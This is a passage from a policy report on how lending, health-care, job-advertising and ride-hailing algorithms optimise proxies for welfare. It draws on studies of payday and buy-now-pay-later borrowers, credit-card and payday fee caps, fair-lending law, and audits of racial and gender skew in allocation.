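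The offer reduced borrowing by about four percentage points, though borrowers had predicted 20, and experienced borrowers predicted this no better than novices. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people forgot about an unfamiliar reward, or that their need for cash varied more than they realised. Borrowers who can predict their behaviour with a familiar product may therefore predict badly when a platform gives them a new kind of loan or a much higher limit.

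### What the model implies for bans and repeat loans

Allcott and colleagues used these answers to estimate the two numbers in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model. They estimated present bias, β, at between 0.74 and 0.83, where 1 would mean no bias, and the borrowers' own estimate of it, β̂, at between 0.76 and 0.87. The borrowers were clearly present-biased and were aware of it.

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, even slight naivety can cause a large loss. Allcott and colleagues get a different result because they let the difficulty of repaying vary from one payday to the next. A borrower who puts off repayment in a bad week will often repay in a good one, so a small error about herself has a small effect. For a borrower who knows her own bias, they prove that

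C ≤ C₀ / (1 − (1 − β)μ)

where C is her expected cost of repaying, including hardship, C₀ is the same cost for someone without present bias, and μ is the chance of borrowing again. If β is 0.74 and μ is 0.75, present bias raises the cost by at most 24%.

They then simulated several regulations. In the table, 100% is the benefit that a borrower without present bias gets from payday loans capped at $500, and zero means that a borrower is no better off than she would be without access to payday loans. The ranges cover two assumptions about how strongly demand responds to price.

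| Policy | Borrowers as estimated | Borrowers as the experts imagined them |
|---|---|---|
| Loans capped at $500 | 89–96% | 47–81% |
| Cap lowered to $400 | 80–89% | 47–76% |
| $500 cap, with full repayment required by the third period | 93–97% | 88–96% |
| Payday ban that sends borrowers to loans with a 25% fee | 75–90% | 26–72% |

A ban on all such loans would eliminate the benefit, so it would hurt borrowers in both columns. Limits on repeat loans help borrowers in both columns, and in some but not all of the versions that Allcott and colleagues tried. They help because they make borrowers repay sooner, as the borrowers had wanted at the start. The experts' column is less realistic, since the borrowers it describes would take repeat loans more often than real borrowers do.

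The Marginal Revolution blog post *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) presents the paper as a case against most common regulations. That fairly describes the model's results, but the model assumes answers to much of what people dispute about payday loans. It corrects for present bias and mistaken forecasts, and otherwise assumes that borrowers correctly judge what a loan is worth to them. If a borrower overlooks a cheaper loan or misjudges the purchase she is borrowing for, the model counts a benefit that she doesn't get. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their results apply to a market where loan sizes are already limited and lenders must disclose their charges.

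### Regret and understanding in buy-now-pay-later

Newer forms of credit give borrowers less experience to draw on. A typical buy-now-pay-later plan splits a purchase into four payments over six weeks and charges no interest if the customer pays on time. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve's *What is Buy Now, Pay Later?* reported that 16% of the nearly 13,000 American adults surveyed had used such a plan in 2025. Most users gave reasons that suggest a free choice, such as wanting to spread out payments (87%) or finding the plan convenient (82%). The least common reason was having no other accepted way to pay.

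But 26% had paid late at least once in the past year, and 11% had a payment that triggered an overdraft or similar bank fee. Among people who used the plans for groceries or food delivery, the Federal Reserve (2026) found that 43% had paid a late or overdraft fee, compared with 21% of all users. Lenders wrote off only 1.8% of these loans in 2023. Most lenders collect automatically from the customer's bank account, so a lender can be paid on time while the bank charges the customer a fee, and a system trained on repayment would treat that loan as a success.

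Surveys by companies give mixed results. According to ABC 17 News, 26% of users in a 2025 survey by Motley Fool Money said they had regretted using the service once they realized the full cost. The share of loans regretted could be much smaller. If 100 users each made ten purchases and 26 of them regretted one, they would regret 2.6% of the loans. They may also have regretted what they bought more than how they paid for it. In an industry-commissioned survey by HarrisX (2026), 87% of users said the plans had helped them avoid high-interest debt, which someone who regretted using the service could also say.

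Many users of buy-now, pay-later plans do not seem to know the terms well. *Risk Perception on Buy-now, Pay-later Platforms* reports a 2022 experiment with the lenders Affirm and Afterpay in which most users struggled with basic facts such as the number of instalments and how often they were due. A trade survey cited in EMARKETER's *When BNPL moves into the monthly budget, payment awareness falls apart* found that one in three users who relied on the plans for essentials sometimes didn't know when their next payment was due.

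The evidence on whether Buy Now, Pay Later users have alternatives is also mixed. Wang (2026) says in the Richmond Fed briefing *Buy Now, Pay Later* that users generally keep access to traditional credit. Yet in a survey by the loan marketplace LendingTree, 54% said they couldn't make ends meet without the plans, according to Shopifreaks' *Nearly half of U.S. Buy Now Pay Later users paid late* (2026). Both could be true of someone whose credit card is expensive and close to its limit. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, says in *Protections to help Buy Now Pay Later borrowers navigate their financial lives* that users are almost twice as likely as other people to be in serious financial distress, but it finds no consistent evidence that the borrowing causes medium-term indebtedness.

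Surveys of users also leave out the people lenders refused. Some may regret not getting a loan, and others may be relieved a year later.

### Whether choice is evidence of welfare

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1787 that nobody should stop a sane adult from borrowing freely and with open eyes. The modern version of his argument is that a borrower knows things a lender or regulator does not, such as how badly she needs the car or how much a funeral matters to her. She can also weigh keeping a job against months of worry, which no index can do for her. Refusing her a loan for her own good is paternalistic and may be a mistake. The experts' poor guesses about payday borrowers support this worry. Leading economists also disagreed about policy in a separate poll, where 33% thought banning payday loans would make consumers better off, 25% disagreed and 37% were uncertain.

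Critics reply that people who borrow under pressure, with few alternatives and little idea of what repayment will involve, are not making the kind of choice Bentham had in mind. But a lack of alternatives does not by itself make a loan harmful. Suppose a woman would lose 100 if she were refused a loan, and 70 through the fees and strain of an expensive one. She is right to take the expensive loan, because it leaves her 30 better off than a refusal would. A loan with only 20 in fees and strain would leave her 80 better off, so we can learn little from her choice about whether the terms are fair. Refusing her the expensive loan would help her only if it led to a better one.

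Misprediction is a more direct objection, because a borrower who underestimates the cost may accept a loan that leaves her worse off than if she had been refused. The payday experiment suggests that this concern is serious for novices and smaller for experienced customers. Pressure can have the same effect if it keeps people from trying to understand the terms, as it did for several of the Indian borrowers.

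### What to tell the system to maximise

If choice is the best evidence, a lender could measure welfare by how much more than the price informed borrowers would pay for a loan. It could estimate this by varying prices at random and recording who accepts. But a system rewarded for acceptance alone might learn to hide fees or to offer loans late at night, when people are tired. An acceptance should therefore count only if the borrower can state the cost and the due dates, and if borrowers like her usually predict their repayments correctly.

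If borrowers' choices are not good enough evidence of their welfare, the lender has to measure what happens after the loan, with a comparison group. It must then decide which outcomes matter. In Nigeria, for example, automatic approval improved well-being but had no detectable effect on income. Asking borrowers whether they regret the loan avoids some of that decision, but minimising regret can exclude people who would gain on average. On the first terms in the earlier numerical example, a borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying has an expected gain of 3, but 30% of such borrowers will regret the loan if everyone who defaults does. A system trained to minimise regret would refuse them all, and its measured regret rate would be low because people who are refused a loan are not asked.

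A reasonable compromise is to trust experienced borrowers' choices more than novices'. A lender could tell a first-time customer how often people like her borrow again before asking whether she still wants the loan. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such information reduced payday borrowing. The lender could also let customers set their own limit on repeat loans when they first borrow. The lender would not have to override their judgement, but a customer who then faced an emergency might regret the limit more than she would have regretted another loan.

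## What happened when law changed the lender's reward

Lenders have little reason to warn novices or limit repeat loans if doing so costs them money. A law can change the payoff, for example by capping a fee, so that a different policy becomes the most profitable. It can instead impose a constraint, such as a ban on loans that applicants probably can't repay, and let the lender pursue profit within it. Or it can let a court or regulator review the lender's decisions afterward and make it pay.

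### Capping default charges and capping prices

In the earlier example, a lender that gained 20 on a repaid loan and collected 70 from each defaulter approved anyone with a repayment probability above 0.60, but borrowers broke even only at 0.8125. If a law cuts what the lender can collect to 10, a default costs it 90, so its cut-off rises to 0.818, while the borrower's break-even point falls to 0.70. The lender stops making the harmful loans, but it now refuses people between 0.70 and 0.818, who would gain from a loan on the new terms.

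A cap on the ordinary charge, by contrast, can lead a lender to refuse applicants who would benefit from a loan. If the lender that collects nothing from defaulters has to lower its charge from 20 to 10, its cut-off rises from 0.833 to 0.909. An applicant with a 0.90 chance of repaying would gain 30 from the cheaper loan, up from 21, but the lender will no longer make it. A lender with market power that had been charging far more than its costs could keep lending under the same cap.

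### Fee limits on American credit cards

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (CARD Act) reduced what US banks earned when customers exceeded their credit limits or paid late. From February 2010, a bank could charge a fee for exceeding the limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, it generally couldn't charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

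Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, who also carried out the study of credit limits described earlier, studied the effects in data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks (*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, 2015). Before the legal limits took effect, customers with FICO scores below 620 paid about 21% of their balances a year in interest and another 23% in fees. Banks made more profit per dollar of balance on these customers than on any other group.

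The Act did not cover cards for small businesses, which banks market and assess in much the same way. Agarwal and colleagues used these cards as a comparison group:

effect of the Act = change on consumer cards − change on business cards

If fees fell by 6 points on consumer cards and by 1 point on business cards, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 points. The method assumes that fees on the two kinds of card would have kept moving together without the Act.

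For customers with credit scores below 660, fees fell by 5.3% of balances a year, or about $58 per account. For everyone else, they fell by 0.5%, or about $8. Applied to all US credit card debt, the savings come to $11.9 billion a year. Most of the fall came from over-limit fees, as banks still let many customers exceed their limits but stopped charging them for it. Banks also replaced $40 late fees with $25 ones, although $35 fees became more common within months as more customers had a recent late payment on record. Customers did not pay late more often after late fees fell. Anyone who would have borrowed the same amount anyway gains from the savings.

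The banks' lobby group argued that the Act had raised interest charges and reduced access to credit. The table gives the estimates for customers below 660 after August 2010, with 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average before the Act | Estimated effect | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, % of balances | 19.1 | −0.5 | −4.2 to +3.2 |
| Banks' total income, % of balances | 35.4 | −6.5 | −11.1 to −1.8 |
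| Credit limit | $2,808 | +$114 | −$493 to +$721 |
| Average balance | $1,159 | −$39 | −$385 to +$306 |
| New accounts per month, % of earlier accounts | 0.76 | +0.09 | −0.36 to +0.54 |

The best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through interest, though the data are consistent with a recovery of up to 61%. The evidence on access is weaker. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly half in new accounts to a rise of about 70%, so banks could have turned away many new customers without the study detecting it.

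In theory, lenders will make up for a banned fee if they compete so hard that they earn no excess profit, or if customers notice every charge and respond only to the total. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that neither condition held. In the competitive version of Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, by contrast, lenders return the revenue from borrowers' mistakes as larger loans. American banks seem to have kept much of this revenue, so a law could take it away without making credit more expensive or harder to get.

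The result may not have lasted. Profit on customers with credit scores below 660 averaged roughly 4% to 5% of balances before the limits, so a loss of 5.3 percentage points looks large enough to eliminate it. Defaults were unusually high in those years, and customers would never have paid some of the lost fees, so the business probably remained worthwhile as the economy recovered. But the study covers less than two years after the Act took effect, and Agarwal and colleagues say they could not examine whether banks later left the market or invested less in it. They also cite a cap on what banks charge shops for debit card payments, after which banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue.

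The Act also required each statement to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months. The share of account holders paying about that amount rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%, perhaps because borrowers who overlook fees also overlook notices. The change saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved.

### The British cap on payday loans

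The UK went further and capped the whole cost of a loan. Since 2 January 2015, payday lenders have been allowed to charge at most 0.8% of the sum borrowed per day and £15 in default fees. Total interest and fees cannot exceed the sum borrowed, so someone who borrows £200 never owes more than £400. The cap applies to most unsecured loans of up to a year with an annual rate of at least 100%.

The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) reviewed the results after two years. It combined credit records with a survey of 1,800 people who had recently got a payday loan, been refused one or stopped using payday loans.

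| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers per year | 1.7 million (2013) | 760,000 (2016) |
| Loans per year | 10.3 million (2013) | 3.6 million (2016) |
| Typical cost of a loan | over £100 | about £60 |
| Share of lenders' revenue from late payment and default | about half | 20% to 25% |

The last row is close to the numerical example. Once the law limited what lenders earned from late payers, lenders became choosier and default rates fell considerably. Debt charities also saw fewer people with payday loan problems.

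The cap was not the only cause of the benefits or of the smaller market. The FCA had begun to regulate these lenders in 2014, when it limited how often they could roll over a loan and how often they could try to take money from a borrower's bank account. (Limits on repeat loans also helped borrowers in Allcott and colleagues' simulations.) Based on the FCA's figures, the number of new loans had already fallen by about 36% between the first and second halves of 2014, though some lenders may have been preparing for the cap. Between the second half of 2014 and the first half of 2015, the amount lent fell by 23% and revenue by 51%, so lenders' revenue per pound lent fell by about 36%, which is easier to attribute to the cap than the earlier fall in the number of loans.

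The FCA estimated that borrowers saved £150 million a year, based on a saving of £40 per loan and five loans per borrower. At that rate, the 60% of borrowers who took three loans or fewer in 2016 saved no more than £120 each, while the 10% who took at least 12 saved £480 or more.

After the cap made payday loans cheaper, new borrowers were still more likely to have a bad credit event, such as a missed payment, than expected from their credit history. The increase was about 3% for people who took a first payday loan in early 2014 and 6% to 8% for those who borrowed in late 2014, and it stayed near that higher level after the cap. The FCA takes this as a sign that price was not the main cause. The loans themselves may not have been the cause either, because someone who has just lost a job is more likely both to borrow and to miss payments, and a credit history from the previous year would not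 show the job loss.

### The people lenders refused

The FCA had expected some applicants to lose access to payday loans, and thought this would generally be good for them. In the survey, 63% of refused applicants said the refusal had been for the best. Only 15% then borrowed from another formal lender, and about 25% turned to informal sources, mainly friends and family. Although 20% had wanted the money to pay a bill, only 1% said they had missed a bill because of the refusal. Credit records showed that refused applicants' debts did not grow faster afterwards, and for many they grew more slowly.

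The FCA found no strong evidence that refused applicants turned to illegal lenders, as critics of caps often warn they will. Of the refused applicants who borrowed informally, 3% said the person they approached lent money for a living. Illegal lenders' customers are hard to reach and reluctant to talk, so a survey could easily miss some of them.

Among people who got a loan, 61% were happy with the decision and 30% regretted it, so about three-fifths of both borrowers and refused applicants approved of how things had turned out. The refused applicants' answers are reassuring, but they do not measure the effect of a refusal. These applicants may be making the best of a disappointment, and most of them may have been refused for reasons unrelated to the cap. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below a lender's cut-off, as the studies of credit card limits did.

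### Duties to consider the borrower

A cap changes what the lender earns but does not require it to consider the applicant's interests. Article 18 of the EU's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires lenders to assess creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer, to prevent irresponsible lending practices and over-indebtedness". Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). The directive extends the rules to loans below €200 and to buy-now-pay-later products, according to a European Parliament summary. *Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a guide for lenders, adds that member states must take measures against abuse, such as caps on interest rates or on the total cost of credit.

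The assessment is meant to serve the consumer's interest, but Article 18 requires lenders to consider how likely she is to meet her obligations, so repayment is still the proxy for her welfare. A borrower who would repay on time by falling behind on the rent could pass the assessment unless national regulators interpret the wording on over-indebtedness broadly.

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm and monitor the results. A payday lender could no longer defend a loan simply by showing that the customer repaid it. But firms decide how to measure a good outcome, and few have a comparison group.

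The EU's AI Act treats systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It will require risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight, but the EU has deferred these duties to December 2027. The duties concern how a lender builds and supervises its system, so a carefully documented system with a human overseer could still maximise profit from late fees.

### American law and discrimination

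US fair-lending law concerns whether lenders treat groups of people fairly, not whether the loans benefit them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, marital status and certain other traits. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes two ways to prove a breach. Disparate treatment means the lender explicitly treated people differently because of such a trait. Disparate impact means a seemingly neutral rule harmed one group more than others.

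In a disparate-impact case, the lender could defend its rule as a business necessity, but the plaintiff could still win by showing that the lender had refused a less discriminatory alternative. Courts generally expected plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants, which is close to equality of opportunity.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the 1974 Act, removed disparate impact from them. The change, set out in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, the agency now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims, but the ban on disparate treatment remains. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB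 received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written by consumer advocates, objects that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted disparate impact for 50 years.

It is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). When Kumar and colleagues wrote, the Supreme Court had never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, although lower federal courts had accepted them since the 1980s.

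The change matters more for algorithms than for loan officers. The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). There will rarely be such evidence against a model trained on payment records without applicants' race, even if the model refuses one group far more often than that group's risk justifies. The old standard may not have threatened lenders much, however. Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate-impact challenge to credit scores. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so plaintiffs had little data.

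Neither version of the law would penalize the lender that collects 70 from each defaulter, as long as it applies the same cut-off to everyone.

### How a rule reaches a learning system

In the table, r(x) is the expected profit from lending to an applicant with features x, and p(x) is the estimated probability that she repays.

| Form of rule | What the system maximises |
|---|---|
| Changed payoff | Expected profit under the capped charges |
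| Constraint | r(x), but only among applicants whose p(x) is above a floor |
| Later check | r(x) − q × F, where q is the chance of a penalty and F is its size |

Changing the payoff requires the least from the lender, because nobody has to estimate welfare. The system learns from its own accounts that late payers have become less profitable, but only from new accounts. A model trained on years of $40 late fees will keep favouring people who pay late until someone corrects the old records or retrains it. The system will also search for other revenue. Banks in 2010 failed to replace their lost fees, but a pricing system that tests thousands of combinations of charges might find substitutes that their managers missed. The simulated taxes on lenders were meant to use the same sensitivity to payoffs for a better purpose.

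A constraint can protect borrowers even if the regulator can't measure their welfare. The lender that collected 70 from defaulters made 600 from the 100 applicants in five bands by lending down to the 0.7 band, and left them 120 worse off. With a floor of 0.75, it would make 500 and leave them 240 better off. The floor would not help the people the lender refused on the other terms. The EU's duty to assess creditworthiness has the same limit, since it gives lenders a reason to refuse people but no reason to approve more.

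The constraint is also only as good as the lender's own estimate of p(x). A lender profits from a model that puts applicants just above the floor when they belong just below it, so a regulator would need to compare the predictions with what borrowers later did. A ban on using race, by contrast, restricts the information the system may use without changing its objective.

A check made after the loan deters harmful lending only if the expected penalty exceeds the profit. If a harmful loan earns the lender an extra 12 and one harmed borrower in 20 wins compensation of 100, the expected cost is only 5, so the lender will keep making such loans. They would become unprofitable only if more than 12% of harmed borrowers won compensation. That is unlikely where borrowers blame themselves for what went wrong, as many did in India.

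Penalties also arrive late. Complaints about payday loans to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service rose by 227% in 2016, after the market had shrunk, and most were about loans made some time earlier. The Ombudsman upheld 59% of the complaints. A system trained on 12 months of profit would have recorded many of those loans as successes. To account for such penalties in time, the lender has to estimate future compensation when it makes the loan and subtract it from the reward.

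### Whether caps and duties cut people off

The number of British payday borrowers fell by more than half in three years, which is the strongest evidence that caps reduce access. The FCA expected the cap to make some applicants unprofitable to serve. Applicants whom lenders refused were also poorer, with an average income of £15,900, compared with £20,400 for those accepted. But applications also fell. Only 4% of former borrowers said they had stopped applying because a lender had turned them down, while far more said their finances had improved.

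The harm from lost access depends on how much the missing loans were worth to borrowers. Before the cap, the FCA predicted that 11% of existing customers would no longer get a loan. If that share held for the 1.7 million people who borrowed in 2013, about 187,000 lost access. They would have to be worse off without payday loans by an average of about £800 a year each to cancel out the £150 million that other borrowers saved. Some may have lost that much, such as a person who lost her job because she couldn't repair her car. But £800 seems high as an average, given that the typical loan was around £240 and most refused applicants said the refusal was for the best.

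The randomized trials of lending are the best evidence that refusals can hurt applicants, but they are not evidence against a cap at the British level. The South African lender whose marginal applicants seemed to benefit charged about 200% a year, and the UK cap of 0.8% a day would have allowed interest of 292%. The Nigerian lender's 15% to 22% for 28 days would also have been within the daily limit. An American payday lender would have to cut its usual charge of $15 per $100 for two weeks to $11.20. A cap of 36% a year would have ruled out all of these loans, including the ones that appear to have helped people.

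## Audits of allocation in health care, job advertising and ride-hailing

Researchers have also audited systems that allocate places in a care programme, views of job advertisements and paid trips for drivers. As in lending, each system based its allocations on something other than what the people affected needed. The three operators stood to lose very different amounts by correcting this.

### Extra care for the patients who cost most

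Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to decide who should get it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It included the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely see. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

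Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients whom the programme would help most. That is hard to estimate, so hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most. The algorithm's manufacturer in turn used medical costs as a proxy for sickness, training the algorithm to predict each patient's costs in the following year, which insurance claims record in detail.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions.

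All these patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to differences in how doctors perceive them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Care that a patient never receives costs nothing, so patients who miss care look healthier than they are when health is judged by cost. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists and costs 10,000 a year, while the other can't leave work for appointments and costs 8,000. If the cut-off is 9,000, a program that selects patients by forecast cost will admit only the first, even if its forecasts are perfect. The problem arose even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

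To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance, so a real system would probably change enrolment less.

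They also trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
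|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. A hospital that switched from predicting total costs to predicting avoidable costs would therefore find more of the patients it could save money on, and it would also enrol more Black patients. Predicting chronic conditions instead would involve a trade-off, because the enrolled patients would account for 18.2% of avoidable costs rather than 21.5%. That share is about the same as when predicting total costs, so a hospital that predicts total costs could switch to either alternative with little or no loss.

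Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked the same number at random from each level of the score, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the label on existing records, and the researchers hoped to build the improvement into a later version.

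Neither the audit nor the new label measured how much the programme helped anyone. If an extra nurse cannot help some very sick patients, choosing patients by a better forecast of illness could still give places to people who would not benefit. Places are also limited, so each sicker patient who gains one displaces somebody else. To measure the benefit, a hospital could assign places at random among patients with scores near the cut-off and compare their health a year later.

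### Who sees a job advertisement

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Whenever it has a space to fill, it holds an auction among advertisers and picks the advertisement with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer in the lumber industry bids 2 per click, and the system predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 0.06 when shown to him and 0.02 when shown to her. If a shampoo advertisement is worth 0.04 for either of them, he sees the job advertisement and she sees the shampoo one, although the employer didn't ask for this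 and may not find out about it.

A job seeker needs to hear about jobs she could do and might want. Predicted clicks are a crude proxy for whether a job suits her, especially if the prediction is based on what people like her usually click on.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to measure this effect. They kept the audience, budget and timing the same and changed only the content. Facebook broke down each advertisement's viewers by gender but not by race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience in which the White voters lived in some regions and the Black voters in others. They could then infer a viewer's race from the region where the advertisement was seen. They could not classify the roughly 10% of views that came from outside these regions.

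The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for the housing advertisements ranged from 51% to more than 72% Black. The job advertisements competed for the same people at the same time, so differences in rival advertisers' bids can't explain these gaps.

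The skew was there from the start, before users had much chance to react. To find out where it came from, Ali and colleagues made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all American users, the audience was still about 60% men for the "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures and predicting whom they would interest. When the researchers swapped the pictures on two running advertisements, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women each clicked as often as before.

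The audience for the same advertisement also changed with its daily budget, from more than 55% men when the budget was very low to less than 45% when it was high, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women. A small employer may therefore reach proportionally fewer women because it has less to spend.

These figures describe access, and only for the advertisements in the study. A woman who doesn't see an advertisement for a lumber job loses something only if she would have applied and doesn't hear about the job elsewhere. Facebook can't easily find out how many women this applies to, because it rarely shows them the advertisement. A lender has the same difficulty with applicants it refuses.

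### Meta's correction and its cost

In 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or ZIP code. The settlement restricted advertisers' choices but did not change the ad auction. In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required it to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Meta later voluntarily extended the new system to job and credit advertisements.

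The Variance Reduction System compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the advertising views that the chosen audience received in the past 30 days, and the delivered share is its share of the views of this particular advertisement:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of an advertisement's views and women 60%, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids for different users to bring the shares of views closer to the eligible shares. Meta must keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81%.

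Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system with 36 pairs of identical advertisements. They gave each one a budget of $20 for 24 hours and declared one advertisement in each pair to be for housing, which switches the system on. They used advertisements for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta may reject a housing advertisement that isn't declared as one.

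Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With it, the variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. The test is somewhat circular, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which would make those advertisements look closer to the target. But advertisements for products that normally attract very different audiences reached similar ones, so the system seems to work for housing.

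The system seems to change the audience much less for job and credit advertisements than for housing ones. A hair-product advertisement reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% Black when the researchers declared it as housing, and 55% to 60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement. They tested only one product on three audiences, but the results suggest that Meta's voluntary standard for jobs and credit is looser than the one it agreed with the government for housing.

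Across the 36 pairs, the correction also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand by 12.02%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. A lender can similarly meet a fairness rule by refusing more applicants from the better-off group.

The settlement allows this because it sets no minimum for how many people an advertisement must reach. It also counts views instead of people. If 100 men each see a job advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance by sex can be zero. Imana and colleagues also found that the rule on how many advertisements must comply treats large and small ones alike. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all views. Meta could in theory leave advertisements of that size uncorrected and still meet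 its target for race, though the study does not show that it does so.

As an alternative, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using the estimates of race it already makes. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal numbers of views. But the experiment shows that much of the extra cost comes from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

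### Uber drivers' pay after dynamic pricing

Uber's system determines which driver is offered a trip, what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. In the UK, Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, starting in London, which sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation depends on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers want more pay per hour, less unpaid waiting and some idea of what they will earn in a shift.

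Uber drivers can't see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) therefore used data protection law, which lets people in the UK demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, they collected the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They matched payments to trips by their times and calculated Uber's share of each fare. The fare data for the year before dynamic pricing were unusable, so the earlier figures for Uber's share end in February 2022.

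| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Left for Uber per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

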